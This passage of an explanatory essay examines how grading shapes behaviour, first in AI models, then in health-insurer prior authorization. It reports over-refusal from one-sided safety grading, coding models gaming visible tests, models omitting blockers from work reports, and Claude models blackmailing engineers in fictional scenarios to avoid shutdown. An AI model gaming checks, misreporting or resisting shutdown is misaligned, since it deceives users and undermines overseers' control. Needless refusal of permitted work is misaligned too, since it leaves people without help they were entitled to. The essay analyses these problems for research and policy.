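The scoring can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. The guesser scores 64 points to the abstainer's 60, despite making 36 false statements. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 28 and the abstainer would still score 60.

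Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluations choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and state both numbers in the instructions. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 matches a threshold of two-thirds. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

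Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60 percent confident scores well if errors lose one point and badly if they lose nine. If the instructions give the penalty, the same model can adapt to either.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading instructions may rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains false statements. Several of the ten use a language model as the grader, which can mark a confident wrong answer as right. If the grader accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.145 points on average instead of 0.10.

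A benchmark can affect models even if nobody trains on it. Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, and a version that abstains more often looks worse. Similar selection favors the review companies that save insurers the most money. Reward models can have a more direct effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference. A plausible made-up answer can then score higher during training than an admission of ignorance, and changing the benchmarks would not prevent this.

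Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can produce hallucinations even if every document is accurate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training documents appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training removes some errors, such as common misconceptions. The argument about grading concerns only why the other errors survive.

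That argument rests on a proof about the best strategy and a survey of how benchmarks award points. This evidence establishes the incentive but does not isolate the effect of the scoring on a trained model. To isolate it, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often each abstains on questions it would have got wrong.

### Refusals that help nobody

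If a score only deducted points for wrong answers, a model could get a perfect score by never answering. Safety training can create the same incentive when the grader penalizes harmful help but ignores needless refusals. A refusal then scores zero and an answer scores zero at best, so refusing everything guarantees the highest possible score.

Developers can avoid this by also rewarding useful answers, but the result depends on the balance between that reward and the penalty for harm. Suppose a harmless answer earns one point and a harmful one loses nine. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of harm is below 10 percent. Given 100 requests that each have a 15 percent chance of being harmful, the model scores best by refusing them all, including about 85 harmless ones. That could be the right policy if the harm is serious enough, but few people would want it for everyday questions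 about medicines or computer security.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its grading for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. They sometimes refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones, because the same information can serve either purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with more suspicious wording.

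The new method grades what the reply contains. One grader gives it a score h for helpfulness and another a score s for safety, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = h × s.

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer alternative. OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores to get the reward. Suppose someone asks a risky chemistry question. Complete instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous instructions would get a reward of 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

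Multiplying the scores still allows some trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A very helpful reply with a minor safety violation might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.8. It would beat a fully compliant reply that scored 0.7 for helpfulness.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They gave each model about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, collected four replies to each, and had a reasoning model grade them. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Among replies graded safe, those from this model scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless requests and more than a point higher on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

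The large gain on malicious requests is partly due to the grading scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives a higher one. The new training rewards those same additions. But people who did not see OpenAI's policy also preferred the new replies when they compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, first from the controlled pair and then from o3 and GPT-5.

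| Human reviewers' judgments | Trained to comply or refuse | Trained with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

Comparing the controlled pair isolates the effect of OpenAI's new safety training as a whole, which changed both the example replies and the reward. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 does not isolate that effect, because those models also differed in design, data and general ability.

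The failures that remained were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the controlled pair, the new method did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. A reward that lets helpfulness outweigh a small violation could produce this pattern.

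The experiment does not test whether punishing only harmful help makes models refuse too much. OpenAI had rewarded the comparison model for refusing correctly, so its grading already covered both harmful help and unnecessary refusals. Yuan and colleagues cite other work showing that too much emphasis on harmlessness causes over-refusal. Their own results show the advantage of grading a reply's content over grading the decision to refuse. They report how helpful the safe replies were, but not what share of harmless requests each model refused. Among their main results, the small gain on harmless requests comes closest to measuring over-refusal.

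OpenAI still uses the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of safe completions for ordinary chats, users under 18 and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Other researchers are also trying to improve on bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but steers the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

The balance may have shifted again in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted two new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The adjustment may have been necessary, but it could also have made the models refuse more harmless requests. Jailbreak tests would not reveal this, because they use requests that the models are supposed to refuse.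 To detect it, OpenAI would have to compare how often the models refused harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones before and after the change.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey, counts a model's change to a piece of software as correct if it passes a set of tests. The tests check only certain inputs, but the user wants the software to work on all of them. Programming still seems easier to grade than conversation, because a computer can run the code.

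If a shop asks for a program that calculates delivery charges and tests it on five orders, a model could pass by writing a program that applies the shop's rules, or one that recognizes the five orders and returns the expected charges. The second program satisfies the check without doing what the check was meant to ensure, like the firms in Ecuador that declared exactly the revenue in the tax authority's notice.

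The incentive to take such a shortcut depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests on 95 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, while a shortcut passes on 80 percent of either. Honest work is then rewarded more often on easy tasks, and shortcuts are rewarded more often on hard ones. On 100 hard tasks, a model that always works honestly passes 30. If training leads it to take shortcuts on half of them, it passes 55, but only 15 of its programs do what the user asked, down from 30.

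Researchers can check for shortcuts in a model's code with hidden tests, which the model never sees and which play no part in its training. A growing gap between results on the visible and hidden tests would be consistent with shortcuts. It could also appear if the hidden tests were harder, so researchers would need to read some of the code or use hidden tests of similar difficulty. To isolate the effect of grading, they could train one copy of the model on the visible tests alone and another on a larger, changing set.

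An AI grader can assess more of a model's output than tests do, but its score may still not reflect what the user asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user intended. He says the model often expands a task beyond what the user asked for. This is consistent with training against an AI grader, but it is a commentator's impression and does not show how OpenAI graded the model.

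OpenAI's own figures cover a broader range of misconduct and show improvement. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio does not measure how often either model satisfied the tests without fulfilling the request. If such shortcuts made up a tenth of Sol's flags, they could have doubled while the total still halved. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of grading, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

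Tests can also discourage a model from admitting failure. On SWE-bench, a model that stops and explains why it cannot repair the software scores zero, the same as one that submits a useless repair. Any attempt that might pass therefore has a higher expected score than an honest report that the repair is impossible.

### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent's summary of finished work can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report from three spreadsheets, and one of them is missing. The agent uses the other two and writes that it has updated the report. A grader that checks each statement may find nothing wrong, but the user will assume the figures are complete.

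OpenAI found a problem of this kind in GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

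News coverage described the change more dramatically. The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that Astra was "twice as likely to hide coding failures" in OpenAI's tests, according to Owen (2026) in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*. Owen points out that the headline doesn't specify what Astra was compared with. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 2 to 4 percent and a rise from 40 to 80 percent are both doublings.

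One-sided grading could produce such omissions. For example, a grader might reward finished work and check reports for false statements. It might give 0.6 to a report that mentions the missing file, 0.8 to one that leaves it out, and 0.2 to one that falsely says all three files were used. With these invented scores, training would reduce false claims and increase omissions. This would be substitution, because omission hides the missing file almost as well as the false claim does but avoids the penalty. OpenAI's test results do not show that it trained the models this way.

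Brevity is another plausible explanation. OpenAI says the new models get better results on demanding tasks while writing less, and a model that has learned to be brief may drop a warning along with other details. If a score for brevity caused this, the problem would still come from grading, but from rewarding short reports rather than from checking only statements.

Researchers could test whether a model leaves obstacles out of its reports for brevity or because training rewarded it for appearing to finish. They could plant two equally important details in each task, one about an obstacle and one that doesn't make the work look less complete. A model that is only being brief should omit both about equally often. If it mainly omits the obstacle, the reward explanation becomes more likely. To show that the grading was the cause, researchers would still have to retrain copies of the model with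 a grader that compares the report with a log of the work.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and says they substantially reduce the omissions. The models can therefore report many of these obstacles when told to. This doesn't show why the models left the obstacles out, since an explicit instruction could overcome either a habit of brevity or a learned preference for reports that look successful. The instructions also don't change the models' training, so people who use the models through other software may still need to add similar instructions.

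### Training on cases like the test

Once developers find a fault, they can train the model on similar cases until it passes the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied whether such training also improves behaviour in other situations. They worked on the company's Claude models, some of which had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

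The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
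| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI discusses what to do, so the examples look quite unlike the test. They worked as well as 28 times as much text about test-like situations. The copy trained on advice also had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits.

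Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test before releasing it. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Kutasov and colleagues say training on the test is risky because it removes the evidence of a problem without removing much of the problem.

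Besides their variety, the advice examples benefited from a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate in the test was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The choice of grader also mattered for the test-like scenarios, where selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used in its regular training worked even worse than asking a language model to check that the AI had behaved well.

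These experiments isolate the effect of the training examples, because the copies started from the same model. They provide less evidence about scoring, since most used supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

The researchers concluded that the original blackmail came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which is also different from substitution. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no software tools, while the test let it act through tools. They concluded that the model fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining, possibly from science fiction about rogue AI. They also considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded misbehaviour, but alignment improved during reinforcement learning. A fault in an unreviewed class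 of output can therefore predate the review.

Researchers could fill the gap without training models on blackmail. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, misbehaviour in the test fell substantially, even though the tools were no use for the requests. In another experiment, stories about admirable AIs and documents about the constitution together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

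How far training generalizes also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. The same grading could therefore improve ungraded behaviour in one model and leave it unchanged in another.

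## Ways to check the other outputs, and what they cost

Grading some of a language model's outputs only sometimes improves the ungraded ones. Overseers of insurers and public agencies can't count on this either, so they have to inspect the other outputs, limit them with rules or make them unprofitable. There is little evidence on which approach works. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence guide from an association of health researchers, describes strong studies of what prior authorization does but found no rigorous published evaluations of deadlines, exemptions for reliable doctors or insurers' voluntary pledges.

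### Auditing a random sample of everything

A regulator could take a random sample of all of an insurer's outputs, including approvals, partial approvals, dismissals and pending requests, and have independent clinicians judge each sampled case. As with random tax audits, the sample would include cases that nobody had reason to suspect.

Suppose a share p of an insurer's partial approvals are wrong. The chance that n randomly drawn approvals contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent if p is 1 percent and n is 300. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 randomly drawn approvals can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, when a sample of n contains no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues took this shortcut from the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons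 whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

| What the auditor wants to show | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 60 |
| Error rate below 1% | 300 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Below 1% in each of ten patient groups | 3,000 |
| Below 1% in each of ten patient groups, for each of four kinds of output | 12,000 |

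If the auditor instead splits one sample of 300 evenly among ten patient groups, each group has only 30 cases, and finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. Even with 300 cases per group, if every group had an error rate of 1 percent, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one group's sample contained no errors. To be 95 percent confident that all ten groups have error rates below 1 percent, the auditor needs about 530 error-free cases in each.

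Most audits will find some errors. Six errors in a sample of 300 would suggest an error rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. Auditors also miss some errors. If they notice only 60 percent of them, finding none in a sample of 300 means only that the true rate is below about 1.7 percent.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. The National Health Law Program (2025) reports that a 2022 federal audit of Keystone First, a Medicaid plan in Pennsylvania, judged 76 percent of a sample of denials improper, most often because of missing documentation. The inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage denials found 13 percent improper, but it counted a denial as improper only if the request met Medicare's coverage rules. Both audits sampled only denials, so they can't show how often plans wrongly shorten or delay care.

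A small sample can measure errors well but barely deters them. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 partial approvals a year and saves 467 dollars on each wrongful one, as in the earlier example. Auditors read 300 of the approvals and catch 60 percent of the errors in them. Each wrongful partial approval then has less than a 0.2 percent chance of being caught, and the penalty would have to be about 259,000 dollars to make it unprofitable.

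The regulator could instead charge the insurer for the estimated number of errors in the whole class. The federal government will similarly charge states for food aid based on a sampled error rate. If six of the 300 cases are wrong, the insurer would pay for about 2,000 errors instead of six. A regulator worried about overcharging could use the lower end of the plausible range, about 700.

At half an hour per case, 3,000 reviews take 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one clinician. A large insurer's regulator can easily afford that, but auditors cannot sample requests that doctors never submit, whatever the budget. AcademyHealth considers these unsubmitted requests the largest and least measured effect of prior authorization.

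### Approvals need not wait for the audit

An insurer can have its approvals checked as well as its denials without delaying treatment, if it sends each approval at once and lets auditors read the file afterwards. Checking approvals before they are sent could delay patients who should get their treatment. The Social Security Administration's random review of judges' approvals delayed disability payments in this way, because reviewers read the files before the agency paid.

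This arrangement is compatible with automating easy approvals, which Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues also favour in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026). If an audit later finds that an approval was wrong, the insurer can correct its software and pay for the treatment.

Auditing afterwards works less well for decisions that withhold care, because it doesn't help patients whose cases the auditors didn't sample. Even sampled patients may benefit only if the auditors finish within days. This is a reason to have a clinician check partial approvals before they take effect and to audit full approvals later.

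### A clinician for anything short of full, prompt approval

Some laws already require a clinician for partial approvals, and a few restrict how insurers may use software to delay care. A broader rule would require a clinician to review every output except approval of the whole request by the deadline. New Mexico comes close for automated decisions. According to NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), from the association of state insurance regulators, a health professional there must review any request that an automated system has "pended or denied" on grounds of medical necessity. (To pend a request is to put it on hold.)

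Reviewing partial approvals as well as full denials adds fairly little work. If an insurer's clinicians now read only full denials, and its mix of decisions matches Medicare Advantage's in 2024, adding partial approvals would increase their caseload by about 37 percent. Without more staff, they would have about a quarter less time for each case.

Extending clinician review from denials to delays and dismissals could cost far more. In Innovaccer's figures for the WISeR pilot in Ohio, dismissals and requests waiting for records together seem to outnumber denials by about three to one. If clinicians had to approve each delay, some patients would wait longer while that approval was pending.

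Fourteen states require specialists to review denials. David Howard and a co-author warn in *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* (2025) that such requirements may lengthen delays and raise costs for insurers, which could lead insurers to approve wasteful care. The extra reviews may also be superficial. Mello and colleagues describe a "toothless" version of human review, in which an AI tool's summary of the file suggests the answer before the reviewer considers the case. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without such a summary.

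Somebody also has to decide which outputs count as full approvals. Suppose a doctor requests thirty days in a nursing facility, the insurer's reviewer says by phone that the insurer will approve only sixteen, and the doctor changes the request to sixteen. The insurer can then approve the new request and record a full approval. Even without such a call, a partial approval may not count as adverse. NAIC's description of the process groups partial approvals with approvals and uses "adverse determination" only for denials.

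An insurer that classifies its own decisions has an incentive to choose the label that avoids review. A regulator could settle many borderline cases by comparing what the doctor first requested with what the insurer had agreed to cover by the deadline. If the insurer agreed to less, or agreed late, a clinician would have to review the case whatever the insurer called it. Auditors could check a sample of recorded full approvals against the doctors' files. Insurers might respond by persuading doctors to ask for less from the start.

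### Approval by default when the deadline passes

Some states treat a request as approved if the insurer doesn't answer in time. The table shows the rules for standard requests as NAIC describes them.

| State | Time to answer | If the insurer misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2 business days | Approved |
| Michigan | 7 days | Approved |
| New Hampshire | 7 days if electronic, otherwise 14 | Approved |
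| New Mexico | 7 days | Approved |
| Tennessee | 7 days | Approved, unless the insurer has questioned medical need |
| Nevada | 5 working days | Approved, but the insurer may deny it later |

Maryland also treats a request as approved if the decision is late, according to the statute on the legal website CounselStack. Nevada's version protects patients less, because a doctor who relies on the automatic approval may not get paid.

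There seems to be no published evaluation of these rules, but the earlier example suggests that a default would achieve little on its own. In that example, delay gained the insurer an average of $450 because 45 percent of patients gave up. If a seven-day default cut that share to 5 percent, delay would gain only $50, but a wrongful denial would still gain $400 under full review. An insurer choosing between the two would switch to denial, and 40 of every 100 patients would go without care instead of 45.

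A penalty above about $580 per reversed denial would make denial less profitable than waiting out the week. But the insurer could still save $467 by approving sixteen of thirty days just before the deadline, unless someone checked partial approvals.

Reviewers who are short of time may also deny requests they haven't read properly. AcademyHealth expects the new federal deadlines to increase denials, as did the commenters who warned CMS. Default approval adds to this pressure because an insurer that misses the deadline has to pay for the treatment.

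Drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide some evidence on the effects of rushed reviews. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a study of 313 approved drugs. Of the 97 approved in the last two months before a deadline, 14 percent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. Daniel Carpenter, who led the study, said it could not establish whether the deadlines caused the problems. Drugs that are hard to evaluate may both take longer to review and carry more risk.

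Under a default rule, an insurer's reviewers would have to deny a request before the deadline to stop its automatic approval. Regulators could look for hasty denials by comparing the error rate of denials issued on the last day with that of earlier denials of similar requests. Cohen, Gurun and Li propose a similar safeguard for drugs in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, since the FDA's reviewers met their deadlines by approving drugs. Regulators would re-examine some drugs approved during busy periods before finally releasing them.

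Under the Tennessee provision that CounselStack reproduces, insurers can also prevent automatic approval by asking for more information within the time limit. In New Jersey, an insurer that answers late may not cite lack of authorization as a reason not to pay. But if the doctor doesn't answer the insurer's request for information within 72 hours, the law treats the original request as withdrawn, according to CounselStack (2023). An insurer could therefore lower its denial rate by replacing some denials with questions that busy doctors fail to answer.

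### Time from first request to treatment

Deadlines and published response times cover only the wait for a decision. In September 2026, MGMA, an association of medical practices, asked 178 practice leaders how prior authorization had changed since the federal deadlines took effect. According to Physicians Practice's *Prior auth got a federal clock in 2026* (2026), 44 percent said the process had become slower and 7 percent said it had become faster. Those who found it slower blamed status checks, calls with insurers' doctors and heavier demands for documents. The deadlines don't limit any of these. The poll records the impressions of people who dislike the process, so it doesn't measure how much longer patients waited.

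A better measure would cover the time from the doctor's first request to the patient's treatment, including any resubmissions, and would also count patients who give up. Suppose 100 patients need a treatment. Sixty get it after 10 days, 20 get it after 40 days, and 20 give up, so the average wait among those treated is 17.5 days. If the process becomes so tiresome that the 20 who waited 40 days also give up, the average falls to 10 days. But the share of all patients treated within 60 days falls from 80 to 60 percent, which correctly shows that access has worsened.

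Kyle and Keating measured such effects from insurance claims in a study that AcademyHealth describes. They looked at Medicare patients who were already taking a cancer drug when their plan began to require prior authorization for it. Compared with similar patients in other plans, these patients waited about 10 days longer for their next refill, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high.

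Researchers can also use claims to measure the effect of requests that nobody submits, if they compare everyone who faces a requirement with people who don't. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used Medicare's random assignment of low-income patients to drug plans to make this comparison. Patients whose plan restricted a drug were 26.8 percent less likely to get it, and about half of those who went without it because of the restriction took no drug at all.

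But less treatment is not always harmful. When Medicare began requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, spending on them fell by 77 percent, and researchers found no worsening in the measures of access and health they tracked. Regulators would need health outcomes or a sample of medical files to tell whether untreated patients needed the care. They would also need to allow for waits that insurers don't control, such as a hospital's surgical waiting list.

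The measure starts only when a doctor requests approval, so insurers could improve their figures by discouraging that first request. Howard and his co-author similarly warn in *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* that publishing denial rates may lead insurers to make filing more difficult. Insurers could also approve care promptly and refuse to pay for it later. AcademyHealth cites early analyses of hospital bills in which claim denials rose as prior authorization declined.

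More detailed data can still lead to reform. In 2025, Massachusetts required insurers to submit counts of prior authorization requests for each type of service. According to KFF, the state then banned prior authorization for many services within insurers' networks, including some with high approval rates, such as physical therapy.

### Paying the same for every answer

Overseers would have less to inspect if the system earned the same for every output. WISeR's quality multiplier can reduce the fee for a denial by at most 10 percent, so denials are still the only decisions that earn a fee. Some states regulate how individual reviewers are paid. According to NAIC, Minnesota bars financial incentives based on how many adverse decisions a reviewer makes, and New Jersey bars tying the pay of physicians who deny requests to their approval or denial rates. Under both rules, the insurer still keeps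 the money it saves from denials.

If every decision paid the same, the decisions that cost least to make would be the most profitable. Suppose a review company gets 50 dollars for each request it closes. An automatic approval costs it 2 dollars, a dismissal costs 5 dollars, and a denial read by a clinician costs 40 dollars. The company makes a profit of 48 dollars on the approval, 45 on the dismissal and only 10 on the denial, so it has a reason to approve or dismiss almost everything.

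Paying the company its costs plus a fixed 10 dollars would make all three equally profitable, but would give the company little reason to work efficiently. A bonus for accuracy in a random sample of all outputs would reward correct decisions more directly. The overseer would then have to decide how many mistaken approvals are as bad as one wrongful denial.

Making an insurer indifferent is harder because it collects premiums and pays for treatment. *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* suggests that payment models could reduce the need for prior authorization by better aligning insurers' and doctors' interests. But if doctors shared in the savings, some might stop recommending expensive treatments, leaving no request to inspect.

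Removing the incentive to save can also be expensive. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes grew from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, before WISeR began reviewing them. According to AcademyHealth, Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted these products, spent about 93 percent less on clinically similar patients.

### Whether to announce what inspectors will check

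Inspectors who can't check everything must choose whether to reveal where they will look. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses this choice using the example of speeding. Suppose police can patrol 10 of 100 miles of road, drivers value speeding at 20 dollars a mile, and the fine is 100 dollars. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. If the police keep their locations secret, the expected fine on each mile is 10 dollars, so drivers speed everywhere. If the fine is instead 300 dollars, the expected fine under secrecy is 30 dollars a mile, so drivers slow down on all 100 miles.

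Announcing the locations is therefore better when enforcement is too weak to deter speeding everywhere. Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. Students who find learning difficult should know exactly what a test will cover, because otherwise they may not study at all. Students who learn more easily will learn more if the test is less predictable.

Firms' responses to Ecuador's weakly enforced tax notices are consistent with this. Firms that raised their declared revenue closed more of the gap when the notice stated its size, but they also raised their declared costs by almost as much.

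A driver who slows down on one mile does not gain an extra chance to speed on another, but an insurer that gives up a wrongful denial can delay the same request instead. If delay is nearly as profitable as denial, announcing a check on denials may protect few patients.

Unpredictable inspection can cover all outputs but needs larger penalties. Suppose an insurer gains 450 dollars from each wrongful output in any of five classes and must return that gain if caught. The regulator can inspect only one class each quarter, and its inspectors catch 60 percent of the errors there. If the regulator announces the class in advance, an additional penalty of 300 dollars per error caught removes the expected profit in that class, but the insurer can move to the other four. If the regulator chooses the class at random after the quarter ends, removing the expected profit in all five takes a penalty of 3,300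 dollars.

The regulator can still publish its definition of an error and the number of cases it will inspect. Only the selection has to stay unpredictable, so that the insurer can't improve one class just before its inspection. The insurer would have to keep complete records of every output, including phone calls in which its staff persuade a doctor to withdraw a request.
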